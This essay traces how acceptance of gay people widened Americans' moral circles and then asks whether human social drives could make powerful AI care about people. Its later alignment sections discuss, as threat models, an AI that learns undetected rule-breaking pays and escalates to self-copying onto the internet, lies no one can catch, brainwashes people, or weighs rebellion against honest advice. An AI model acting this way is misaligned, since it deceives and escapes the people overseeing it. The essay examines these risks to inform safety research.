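If 4 percent of people are gay and all of them have come out, someone with 50 friends and relatives has a 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.87, chance of having at least one who is openly gay. With the same number of gay people, the chance can be below one in five if few of them have come out. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* shows that the share of Americans who reported having a gay or lesbian friend rose sharply in the 1990s. The first National Coming Out Day was in 1988 (Downey, *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*).

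Kumar and colleagues credit the next step, from accepting the daughter to accepting strangers, to what they call moral consistency reasoning. The father sees that there is nothing wrong with his daughter's relationships and realizes he has no good reason to condemn a stranger's. He can avoid this conclusion by deciding that his daughter is an exception, which psychologists call subtyping. He might tell himself that she acts out of love and other gay people do not.

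On this account, the widening of concern required both instinct and reasoning. Sympathy alone would have led the father to accept his daughter and perhaps nobody else. The argument had been available for a long time, but it had little effect on people who had no reason to want its conclusion.

### Does knowing someone change minds?

As Downey notes, Pew's surveys have repeatedly found that people who know they have a gay friend or relative are more tolerant. But gay people are more likely to tell those they expect to take it well, so part of the link must exist because tolerant people are more likely to be told.

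The AIDS epidemic provides a partial check, because illness forced many men to come out to relatives they might not have chosen to tell. Kumar and colleagues cite a study that found anti-gay attitudes declined more in American states with higher rates of HIV and AIDS. Those states also tended to have big cities with large gay communities, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is harder to explain by selective disclosure than the survey results are.

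A comparison with other groups is more revealing. Visitors to the website Project Implicit take the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster they pair one group with good words and another with bad words than the reverse. They also state their preferences directly. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed tests taken by about 9.5 million Americans between 2007 and 2024. The table combines some of their results with the two features that matter to Kumar and colleagues.

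| Bias against | Do most people outside the group have close ties to members? | Can membership stay hidden? | Change in implicit bias | Change in stated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | Yes | Yes | −61% | −86% |
| Black people | Often not | Rarely | −24% | −102% |
| Old people | Yes | No | +1% | −33% |
| Fat people | Yes | No | +13% | −33% |

Nearly everyone loves somebody who is old and somebody who is fat, yet implicit bias against old people hardly changed and implicit bias against fat people rose, although the researchers changed the pictures in the weight test in 2010, which may have affected that result. So loving a member of a group is not enough to change how people feel about the group. Kumar and colleagues point out that sexist men have always had mothers, wives and daughters, but see them through sexist assumptions from the start. People seem to need to form the bond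 before they learn that the other person belongs to the group.

Race partly fits this explanation, because implicit racial bias fell by much less than implicit anti-gay bias. Black and white Americans still live largely apart, and a white person usually knows that someone is black before they become friends, so prejudice can prevent the friendship. But stated racial bias fell by slightly more than 100 per cent, so on average people ended up claiming a tiny preference for black people. It had started at about half the level of stated anti-gay bias and so had less room to fall. Either people did not need close ties to change what they said, or they learned not to admit to racial prejudice.

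### Born this way

Kumar and colleagues add a second explanation, that many Americans came to believe gay people are born gay and can't change. People who consider a trait genetically fixed tend not to blame anyone for it. Experiments in the United States and Europe have found that emphasizing genetic explanations of sexuality increases support for gay rights. The belief also makes subtyping harder, because a father who thinks all gay people share the same inborn nature can't easily regard his gay daughter as an exception.

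The same belief does harm when people apply it to race and sex. Somebody who thinks black people or women are different by nature may conclude that inequality is natural too, and stop looking for discrimination. Kumar and colleagues speculate that the effect depends on the alternative explanation people have in mind. A biological explanation removes blame when the alternative is free choice, as with sexuality, but it removes the reason to act when the alternative is unfair treatment, as with inequality.

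Part of the change was therefore a change of factual belief. A man who used to blame gay people for a choice, and now thinks they had none, may have kept the same moral principle throughout. If so, his moral circle is no wider by the test that Gwern took from C. S. Lewis. Kumar and colleagues think the factual belief may be partly wrong, since culture probably influences sexuality as well as biology, and they warn that acceptance based on it could weaken as people find this out. They would prefer people to accept gay relationships on the grounds that adults should be free to love whom they like.

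### Laws and the recent reversal

The timing of these changes also depended on conditions that neither sympathy nor consistency explains. Kumar and colleagues mention the AIDS crisis, the gay neighbourhoods that grew up in large cities from the late 1960s, and the example of the civil rights and women's movements. They describe a feedback loop in which safer communities let more gay people live openly, their openness changed the minds of friends and relatives, and this made it safer for others to be open.

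Laws may also have contributed. Pacific Standard's *Legalizing Gay Marriage Reduced Homophobia* describes research by the psychologist Eugene Ofosu and colleagues, who found that anti-gay bias was already declining and that it fell about twice as fast in a state after the state legalized same-sex marriage. But states don't legalize at random, so a faster decline in bias could have helped bring about the law.

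The decline also extended well beyond the United States. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois research reveals global implicit bias trends and shifting views on LGBTQ+*, the results announced in the University of Illinois' *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (2025) came from 33 countries and included a marked fall in anti-gay bias. Benedek Kurdi, one of the researchers, partly credited popular media and news coverage. If being gay is about equally common everywhere, personal ties could in principle have changed minds anywhere, but attitudes changed at different times in different countries. The Netherlands legalized same-sex marriage in 2001, and the United States did so nationally in 2015. Kumar and colleagues suggest that openly gay communities may have formed earlier in the Netherlands, though they say this needs more research.

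The American trend has since reversed. In May 2026, Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage had fallen to 65 per cent, and the share who found gay relations morally acceptable had fallen to 62 per cent. Most of the decline was among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage dropped from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent. Among independents, support for same-sex marriage fell by six points and acceptance of gay relations by eight, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

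Charlesworth and colleagues found a similar reversal on Project Implicit. Bias had declined so steadily from 2007 to 2020 that their statistical model forecast further falls, with stated anti-gay bias disappearing. Between 2021 and 2024, anti-gay bias rose instead, as did bias against every other group they studied. Some of the percentage increases are very large because stated bias had been so close to zero. A rise from 0.04 to 0.08 on a seven-point scale would count as a doubling, but few people would notice the difference. The respondents were also volunteers, though the researchers weighted the data to keep the mix of ages, races and politics constant.

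In 2020 half of Americans said the country should do more to ensure equal rights for gay people, but by 2025 only 39 per cent did. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, dispute the more pessimistic interpretation of this decline. They think many Americans have concluded that gay people now have considerable influence and need less help. They also note that the share of people who would be very upset if their child were gay fell from 64 to 14 per cent over four decades.

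Their explanation works for the question about doing more, but not for Gallup's question about morality. Someone who thinks gay people have won enough rights has no reason to decide that their relationships are wrong, yet the share of Republicans who found those relationships acceptable fell by 21 points in four years. Republicans presumably have about as many gay relatives as they did in 2022, so a change in personal contact probably doesn't explain the drop. Gallup notes that conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programmes in this period, which suggests that people adopt and abandon moral views partly because of leaders they trust.

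This reversal counts against the idea that close ties are enough to sustain acceptance, and it is the kind the cultural account predicts. But it is modest so far. Support for same-sex marriage is still more than twice what it was in 1996, and a rise of 44 points followed by a fall of 6 would be unlikely if the moral circle merely drifted in and out.

The order in which feelings and stated opinions changed gives a further hint about the cause. Live Science's *Acceptance of Gays and Lesbians Is Growing Dramatically* reports an earlier study in which stated anti-gay bias had fallen by 26 per cent since 2006 and implicit bias by only 13 per cent. Westgate, one of the researchers, suggested that people may decide to be tolerant before their gut feelings catch up, which fits the view that reasoning leads. Some people may instead have given the answer they thought acceptable. In the recent reversal,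 however, Charlesworth and colleagues found that implicit attitudes changed first and stated ones followed. If both findings hold up, people can reason their way into acceptance before their feelings change, and their feelings can later turn back before their stated opinions do.

### What predicts a wide circle in one person

Researchers can also look for what people with the widest moral circles have in common. Han and Graham, in *Going in, moral, circles*, tested this with 426 students at a public university in the southern United States. Each student marked the outer limit of their moral circle on Waytz and colleagues' list of sixteen categories, which runs from immediate family (1) through people on all continents (9) to all things in existence (16). The students also completed standard tests of moral reasoning, empathy, moral identity, political views and the values they relied on when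 judging right and wrong.

Moral identity is how much someone's self-image depends on being a good person. Its private part is how much being caring, fair and honest matters to them, and its public part is how much they show these traits, for instance through the products they buy. The researchers compared thousands of combinations of predictors to find the one that gave the best forecast without unnecessary predictors.

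Both parts of moral identity, along with a value called care/harm, appeared in every good combination of predictors. Respect for authority, which predicted a narrower circle, appeared in about nine out of ten. The researchers gave moral reasoning a 48 per cent chance of belonging in the model. The two empathy scales were among the weakest predictors, with a 9 per cent chance for taking other people's perspectives and a 4 per cent chance for feeling concern for them.

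The effects are small. In the best model, the average student's circle ended at about step 9. A student one standard deviation above average on care/harm would reach about 9.9. If that student were also one standard deviation above average on both parts of moral identity and one below average on respect for authority, they would reach about 12, which includes every animal on earth, even amoebae. Together, these predictors explained about 10 per cent of the differences between students.

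The empathy and care/harm measures overlap, so feeling for others may still be related to the width of the moral circle. The care/harm questions include one on whether "compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue" and one about hurting a defenceless animal. A student who feels a lot of compassion will score highly on care/harm, so a separate empathy scale adds little. The animal question also comes close to measuring the moral circle itself.

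The result for moral identity has a similar weakness. The scale defines a moral person by adjectives such as caring, generous and kind, and leaves out loyal and obedient. In a society that admired loyalty most, the people who most want to be good might have the narrowest moral circles. The finding does fit Byrnes's suggestion that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate because others would admire it. The wish to be seen as good is one of the social instincts, but it will extend concern only as far as the surrounding culture admires such concern.

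The students' scores show only correlations, so experiments that change one factor are better evidence of causes. Han and Graham cite work by Ladak and colleagues, who found that people felt more moral concern for animals and artificial agents when encouraged to take their perspective. Prompting people to take others' perspectives may therefore widen their moral circles, even though people who say they often do this don't have much wider circles than others.

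### What would settle the question

A good test would need to separate the effect of a personal bond from the effects of arguments and surrounding norms, and to start before anyone's views had changed. Researchers could do this by following the parents of newborns, because nobody can choose whether to have a gay child. They could recruit, say, 10,000 families in several countries and record the parents' attitudes at the start. If 4 per cent of the children were gay and told their parents, there would be 400 families in which the parents had bonded with the child before learning that the child was gay. The early records would let researchers check whether those parents had already been unusually tolerant.

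Each year the researchers would ask a random half of the parents to take their view of how their own child should be treated, whatever it was, and justify it for a stranger's child. If instinct alone widens concern, parents of gay children should warm to gay strangers whether or not they are asked to do this. If reasoning widens it, the change should be much larger among the parents who are asked. If culture widens it, the views of parents in the same country should change together, whether or not their child is gay, and should become less accepting when prominent people turn against gay rights.

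The researchers should also ask about immigrants, transgender people and farm animals. A father who comes to accept gay strangers because his daughter is gay has widened his circle by one group, but nobody yet knows whether such a change makes people more willing to consider other groups.

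## Whether the human record supports building AI on social drives

Some people now care about beings who can do nothing for them in return, whatever mixture of contact, argument and law widened the moral circle. This interests researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want. Many of them expect someone to build systems far more capable than any human, and such a system might not need people's goodwill, just as shoppers don't need the goodwill of hens. If some humans look after hens anyway, something in their brains produces that concern, and engineers might be able to build something similar into AI.

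An AI system that learns by reinforcement has a reward function, code that scores what happens, and it comes to favour whatever has scored well. Byrnes thinks innate drives play the same part in people. He works on the safety of what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical machine that would match human intelligence by learning the way the brain does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he reasons that if people can bring about a good future, machines that resemble them closely enough probably can too, and that if people can't, humanity is in trouble whatever it builds. He wants to know which human drives are worth borrowing, and would leave out traits such as teenage angst and bloodlust.

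### Learning from people who care

Other alignment researchers argue for studying how people form values, without committing to any particular brain circuit. Their main point is that there is certainly a mechanism that can make intelligent beings care about much weaker ones, since some vegans value chickens for their own sake. Nobody can be as sure that an untested design for a safe machine would work. These researchers also note that genes can't list the members of a person's family, let alone chickens, so a crude inborn reward system must lead people to values it doesn't specify. Engineers who understood how that happens might not have to write down everything a machine should value.

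Some object that empathy evolved because it helped people's ancestors pass on their genes, and no machine will go through that history. Defenders of the approach answer that aeroplanes fly without having evolved as birds did. Natural selection explains how empathy arose, but an engineer needs to know how it works, including which rewards shape a child's concern, at what age, and through what experiences. Defenders add that the same principles keep birds and airliners in the air, though no bird can lift a ton. They conclude that nobody should declare that human concern would fail in a more powerful mind before understanding how it works in the human mind.

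That ignorance weakens the optimists' case as much as the pessimists'. The comparison with flight also leaves out testing. Engineers could put a wing in a wind tunnel and measure its lift before anyone boarded the aircraft. Nobody can test a machine's kindness this way, because while people can still switch the machine off, it has reasons to behave well that it will lose once they can't.

Some human drives do control behaviour very reliably. On an AI safety forum, the user beren points out that people rarely manage to defy hunger and other bodily needs, whereas moral ideals influence them much less. He thinks this is because the hypothalamus contains direct drives for food but none for morality or empathy, which people learn from their culture or from other rewards. If he is right, simple drives can steer a very complicated mind, but only towards the things they directly reward. Byrnes would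 dispute part of this, because he thinks compassion has its own circuit. Both could accept that concern for strangers is the weaker force in practice. People rarely skip a meal to give to a famine appeal, for example.

### The kindest person in a thousand

Critics often object that people vary too much in kindness to serve as a model for a machine, but some defenders find the variation encouraging. Picking the best of *n* candidates takes log₂ *n* bits of selection, where one bit halves the field, so only about 10 bits separate the kindest person in a thousand from a typical one. These defenders argue that training a neural network involves far more selection than that, even if the trainers can measure kindness only roughly. They add that people would hardly differ in kindness if it had already reached its limit.

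Bits measure how strongly someone selects, not how much they gain. If kindness follows a bell curve, the kindest of 1,000 people will be, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the kindest of a million people doubles the selection from about 10 bits to 20 but raises the gain only to about 4.9 standard deviations.

Even these figures assume that whoever does the choosing can see kindness directly. In practice they have to use a proxy, such as a questionnaire or a reputation. If the proxy and real kindness both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *ρ*, the average gain from choosing the top scorer among 1,000 is

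*ρ* × 3.2

If a test correlates 0.5 with kindness, the top scorer of 1,000 people will on average be 1.6 standard deviations kinder than the average person, but about one time in thirty will be less kind. Real proxies may be worse. Scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale correlated 0.31 with preferring to help people abroad and 0.24 with willingness to die for a distant group. The top scorer of 1,000 on that scale would on average be only about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean on the first measure and 0.8 on the second. About one time in seven, that person would be less inclined than average to help people abroad.

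Those odds also depend on candidates answering honestly. Someone who knew that the highest score would win could give the most generous answers, and the scale would then mostly measure who wanted to win. An engineer has better tools than a questionnaire, since she can run the same system thousands of times and examine its internal workings. But she needs much more than ten bits of selection to get beyond the best humans, and a capable system may understand what she is testing for.

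The claim that variation implies room for improvement is also hasty. Adults differ in height by more than half a metre, but this doesn't mean a person could be four metres tall. Variation among people shows that kindness can reach the level of the kindest person observed, but not whether it can go higher. A machine with power over everyone might need to be kinder than any human has ever been.

A more serious difficulty is that we can learn little about how people would behave under one set of conditions from how they differ under another. Suppose someone in 1750 had picked the kindest of 1,000 Liverpool merchants by how they treated their servants, neighbours and debtors. That merchant might well have owned shares in a slave ship, much as the devout John Newton captained one.

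The same arithmetic shows how a change of conditions can cancel the gain from selection. Suppose kindness in the new conditions has a correlation of 0.5 with kindness in the old ones, and the new conditions make everyone two standard deviations less kind. The best of the 1,000 keeps 1.6 of his 3.2 standard deviations and loses 2, so he ends up 0.4 below the old average. Nobody could have predicted the drop from the original scores, because it affected everyone equally. Republicans' acceptance of gay relationships fell in a similar way after 2022, and nobody could have forecast that from a survey ranking them by tolerance that year.

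### Kindness between unequals

Most people live among others who could help them, hurt them or tell the neighbours what they did. Critics of using humans as a model for AI suspect that much of human decency depends on this rough equality of power. They point out that people treat animals, which can't retaliate, far worse than they treat one another. They also doubt that anyone would turn out kind if they had been able since childhood to end any dispute by destroying the other side.

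Equality could produce kindness in the way that insurance does. A healthy man may support a rule that everyone deserves care, because he might fall ill himself. Suppose that following the rule costs him 1 while he is well and gains him 10 while he is ill. If *p* is the chance that he will be ill, the rule benefits him whenever

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which holds for any *p* above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The rule also protects people who have always been weak and can never repay him, but that is a side effect, and people could have drawn the rule more narrowly. A machine that never expected to be weak would have a *p* close to zero and no reason of this kind to support the rule at all.

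Some defenders of the human example argue that people's values are stable. Hardly anyone pretends to love their family for 25 years and then turns on them, so the brain's reward learning seems to produce real concern rather than a pretence of it. Critics answer that hardly anyone could gain enormous power through such a betrayal, and that some of the few with the chance have taken it. Good behaviour by people without that chance is therefore weak evidence of how people with it would behave.

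Parents and pet owners are a better reply, because they hold great power over beings they plainly love. A mother could do almost anything to her newborn, yet she gets up four times a night to care for him. This shows that care can survive extreme inequality of power. But selection favoured parental care directly, so it doesn't show an instinct extending beyond what it evolved for. Parental care has also sometimes failed, as infanticide in ancient Greece and Rome shows.

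Pets are a closer analogy to humans' position with powerful AI, since a dog shares no recent ancestry with its owner and gives her only company. Yet the owner decides whether the dog breeds and when a vet should end its life, and she may well eat other animals, such as pigs. People who worry about powerful AI want it to treat humans better than owners treat much-loved dogs.

Vegans are probably the best example of concern that doesn't depend on power. They give up something every day for animals they will never meet, and no authority makes them do it. But they are a small minority, and nobody has shown that they would keep their commitments if they had unlimited power. Defenders of the human example can reasonably answer that an engineer needs to build only one kind of mind, so the existence of a few vegans helps her more than the majority's indifference hurts. Her problem is that nobody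 yet knows what makes a vegan different from a sibling who eats meat.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes examines the question of power through a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist starts from Approval Reward, the pleasure of being liked. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. The pessimist argues that a far more powerful machine could devise lies that nobody could ever expose, so imagining being caught would not restrain it. If it simply wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into admiring it.

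The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, neither of whom they expect to manipulate. Byrnes then examines his own shame. He would hate to be caught lying even if the other person didn't mind, but he happily annoys people in public when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that he fears falling short of his self-image more than he fears other people's anger. If so, someone who takes pride in being honest doesn't need to be watched to stay honest.

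The pessimist's remaining point is that people become unstable or behave badly when they lose contact with others or gain unchecked power over them. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed sane and humble. But Lee did not have absolute power, as Byrnes admits, and one politician is weak evidence. Byrnes thinks that some motives survive extreme inequality, but only if they form in the right way.

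Byrnes illustrates the right way by contrasting two ways a man might become a proud wine connoisseur. If his friends admire connoisseurs, he may learn to seem like one in front of them. Or he may love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and take pride in being one of them. Byrnes thinks a machine that learned honesty in the first way would learn to appear honest, since approval depends on appearances. He hopes that a machine that found confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful would come to take pride in working things out and explaining them truthfully.

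This idea is ingenious but has very little evidence behind it. It rests largely on one man's observation of his own motives, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most. He also can't yet explain how the love of understanding turns into pride in sharing it. The lost-wallet experiment gives the general idea some support, because staff who returned money could probably have kept it without consequences. But about half of the wallets with money were never returned, and the finders were people with only ordinary power.

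Another proposal, from a commenter on Byrnes's notes, doesn't rely on kindness. It suggests making machines averse to risk, so that they prefer a small, certain payment for cooperating to a gamble on taking over. Byrnes objects that this too depends on the balance of power. Suppose a machine has a 50 per cent chance of winning a rebellion, and if it gives honest advice on preventing a disaster, people follow the advice successfully *X* per cent of the time. Failure is equally bad for the machine either way, and winning a rebellion is at least as good for it as peaceful success, so it will choose honest advice only if *X* is above 50. The more powerful the machine becomes, the higher *X* has to be. The commenter thinks honest help would almost always reduce the danger enough to be worth giving, but Byrnes is much less hopeful.

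### Whether the morality that matters is innate

These arguments over power assume that the useful part of human morality comes from inborn drives. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* thinks much of it comes from culture and deliberate reasoning instead. In the commenter's view, even selfish people can push culture towards cooperation when cooperating benefits them, and reasoning extends vague social instincts into general principles. With enough exposure, people come to feel those principles as strongly as they feel their instincts. The commenter's example is the very general compassion that utilitarian philosophers defend. For most of history, people lived beside slaves and saw nothing wrong, and hardly anyone had imagined such compassion before the eighteenth century, but some people now feel it deeply.

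The commenter concludes that designers of a powerful machine should start from the moral views that people have reasoned out and written down, since such a machine should be more saintly than any living person. The commenter would rather have the world ruled by something with the morality of Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, than by a person chosen at random. Drives would still have a role, because designers would need some way to make the machine feel those principles and not merely recite them.

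Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because their drives make them want to, especially when the habits belong to people they admire. He accepts that selfish agents can benefit from cooperating, and that this helps explain why human cultures look as they do, but he doesn't think it would make a machine care about people if it didn't already. He also thinks wide, principled compassion is less foreign to human nature than the commenter claims. In his view, every movement or ideology, including xenophobia, draws on some innate motivation, such as compassion, spite, curiosity or a sense of justice. No movement is devoted to whether trees have an even number of leaves, because people have no innate reason to care.

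He also argues that the existence of any compassion for slaves needs a special explanation, but the centuries of indifference to them do not. A system that learns from reward is indifferent to almost everything, as people are to the number of leaves on a tree.

The comparison to leaves is fair, since drives do limit what people can come to care about. But the list of forces includes some that point in opposite directions. If compassion and xenophobia are both natural, the drives can't explain why one prevails in a particular country, and Byrnes himself says that where people end up may be underdetermined. Much would then depend on culture and reasoning, which is most of what the commenter claimed. A designer who borrowed the human drives would still have to supply whatever steered some people towards abolition and others towards the slave trade.

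The disagreement is also partly about what kind of AI people will build. In the same exchange, Byrnes said he considered the language models of 2025 basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating human writing. He expected reinforcement learning to shape later models more, and competition to favour models that are more determined and more willing to bend rules. He also expected developers to switch eventually to a kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitation at all. If he is wrong about that switch, the part of the human record that matters for AI may be what people have written.

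Imitation has a weakness too, because it copies the moral circle of the writers. A model trained only on the early-1800s English books that Xie and colleagues analysed would probably have been undecided about slavery. Modern text gives a model better views on that question, but the commenter who prefers its morality is judging by present-day values, and text can't reveal mistakes that today's writers all share.

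### Drives and rules under optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process searches for whatever scores best, including ways of scoring well that nobody intended. A designer could try two ways of making a machine's concern for people withstand this pressure. One is to give the machine something like a human drive, which keeps rewarding and correcting its behaviour. The other is to fix the concern in advance, for instance by finding the machine's concept of human flourishing, making it the machine's strongest desire and preventing later experience from weakening it. Byrnes proposed a plan of the second kind in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it.

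To argue for drives, he imagines an all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, Omega offers him a button that will save 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him. He presses it. By the tenth day, the button would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens, and his reward would be a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever know if he pressed it.

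Byrnes compares this with a machine in a laboratory whose rewards depend only on what its trainers can see. It breaks a minor rule, nobody notices and it scores well, so it learns that undetected rule-breaking is rewarded. Its violations grow until it is copying itself onto the internet and gathering resources. Unlike the machine, Byrnes has a reason to stop, because the thought of the dying aliens makes him feel as bad as a stubbed toe would. His compassion persists in their absence for the same reason that a dislike of spiders persists when none is in sight.

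The contrast explains why a designer might prefer a reward that depends on what the machine is thinking. It is weaker as evidence about people, because Byrnes only expects that he would refuse. Shoppers who choose the cheapest eggs make a choice similar to pressing Omega's button, though milder. They save a little money and never see the hen, and most of them know roughly how she lives.

A drive can also cause harm by being too strong. A machine motivated only by sympathy would want people to feel pleasure, and Byrnes thinks it might achieve this by "strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips". In people, pride and respect for others' wishes hold sympathy back, and he hopes that some version of Approval Reward would do the same in a machine. He reasons that very weak sympathy would do nothing and very strong sympathy would overwhelm every other motive, so some strength in between should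 have an effect without taking over. But sympathy might take over at a lower strength than it needs to be useful, in which case no setting would work. He grants that his reasoning isn't airtight and that nobody knows the right setting.

The human record is encouraging, since ordinary people don't force heroin on their friends for their own good. But it comes from people who consider only a few possible plans. Suppose that one possible plan in 10,000 scores extremely well on some measure of people's happiness while harming them. If a planner considers *n* plans at random, the chance of finding at least one such plan is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

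| Plans considered | Chance of finding at least one harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan will usually be safe if it considers ten plans, but will almost certainly choose a harmful one if it considers 100,000. A woman who feels bad about a beggar might think of giving him money or food, calling a shelter, or crossing the road. She has never searched through 100,000 ways to make the feeling go away, so we can't tell from her record whether she would still choose a kind one if she did.

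Whole societies have searched more widely, and their record is less reassuring. Farmers and companies spent decades looking for cheaper ways to produce eggs, and many of the ones they found kept hens where customers would never see them. The customers' sympathy was probably no weaker than their grandparents', but they no longer saw the signs that would have triggered it. Byrnes's pessimist raises a similar worry about a machine that wants universal bliss but also respects social norms. It could follow the norms while gradually shifting them towards bliss. The optimist expects that such a machine would notice what it was doing and disapprove, since it could plan ahead in a way that a whole culture can't.

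A designer can avoid some of these failures by fixing a machine's concern in advance, so that learning can't change it. But the concern has to refer to a concept, and concepts change as a mind learns. Wykeham's instructions to New College had a similar problem, since they depended on a belief in purgatory that most later fellows did not share.

Byrnes expects machines to face stranger versions of this. An unfamiliar action might fit some of a machine's associations with "flourishing" and clash with others, as in his example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up his faith. A person in doubt would think about the case from several angles and keep consulting her feelings until she reached a view. The machine might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or build new concepts to which it attached no value.

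Byrnes adds that people tend to overlook this danger because of how they use such words themselves. When someone asks whether a new way of life is an example of human flourishing, she is largely asking whether it seems good to her, so the concept appears to apply easily to any case. A machine without human feelings would have only the concept's associations to go on. This is the best argument for drives over rules, because it explains what a drive adds that a definition can't. However, the commenter's objections made Byrnes reconsider it. Language models do seem to reason sensibly about many odd cases, and he replied that science fiction had already put such cases into their training text. He said he might have been thinking about the matter wrongly and might return to it.

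By 2026 Byrnes had described a dilemma about whether a machine should keep learning what is good. If it keeps learning from some source of judgements, it will eventually reach conditions in which those judgements no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops, its old judgements will gradually lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable but leans towards continued learning, partly because people already live that way.

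The comparison between AI and people is weaker than it seems, because when one person's values drift, other people, laws and institutions usually limit the damage. Human concern for others has almost never had to work alone. Abolitionists used sympathy to recruit supporters, then relied on an Act of Parliament that applied to planters whether or not they felt sympathy. If the human record supports anything here, it is combining social drives with rules and outside enforcement. Enforcement would be the hardest of these to maintain once a machine was more powerful than the people meant to restrain it.

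### A circle that widens too far

For an AI designer, concern generalizes well only if it reaches the beings she meant it to reach. Writers who cite moral circle expansion as good news for AI usually assume instead that wider is better. Byrnes would not want a machine's circle to widen as freely as some people's have, because he worries that the machine might take resources that could have gone to people and spend them on the "welfare" of teddy bears. He tentatively prefers to tune the machine to care about humans specifically, using detectors for human faces and speech, and to let it treat animals well to the extent that people want it to.

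Numbers make the worry concrete. There are about 8 billion people and, by Anthis and Paez's estimate, over 10¹⁸ insects and other tiny wild animals. If a machine gave each tiny animal just one hundred-millionth of the weight it gave a person, the animals together would count for

10¹⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 10¹⁰

or as much as 10 billion people, which is more than everyone alive. A machine that acted on that total might reasonably turn farmland and cities over to whatever suited insects best. A few philosophers might approve, but hardly anyone who hopes that AI will inherit human kindness has this in mind. People with wide moral circles rarely pose such a threat, because their concern for distant beings weakens quickly and they have little power to act on it.

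Keeping the circle narrow also has drawbacks. A machine that cared only about beings its designers would recognize as human might exclude people whose bodies or minds later technology had changed. It would also leave animals' welfare dependent on how much people care about it, and people's treatment of hens shows how little that can be. But Byrnes thinks people mostly want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice, and a very productive machine might make the sacrifice much smaller.

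Designers can leave out some of the social drives that people inherited. Byrnes would set the switch between friend and enemy permanently to friend, which should remove the pleasure in an enemy's pain. He thinks the AI could still resist bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that it might need some capacity for spite, perhaps at a low level or only during training, to understand people who feel it.

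No human has ever grown up with sympathy and without hostility, so the human record can't show how such a mind would treat strangers. It might avoid the worst cruelties of human history, because many of them depended on seeing the victims as enemies. But people also harm those they feel no hostility toward. Shoppers who buy factory-farmed eggs don't regard the hens as enemies, and most people in eighteenth-century Britain bore slaves no particular malice but rarely thought about them and ate the sugar they produced.
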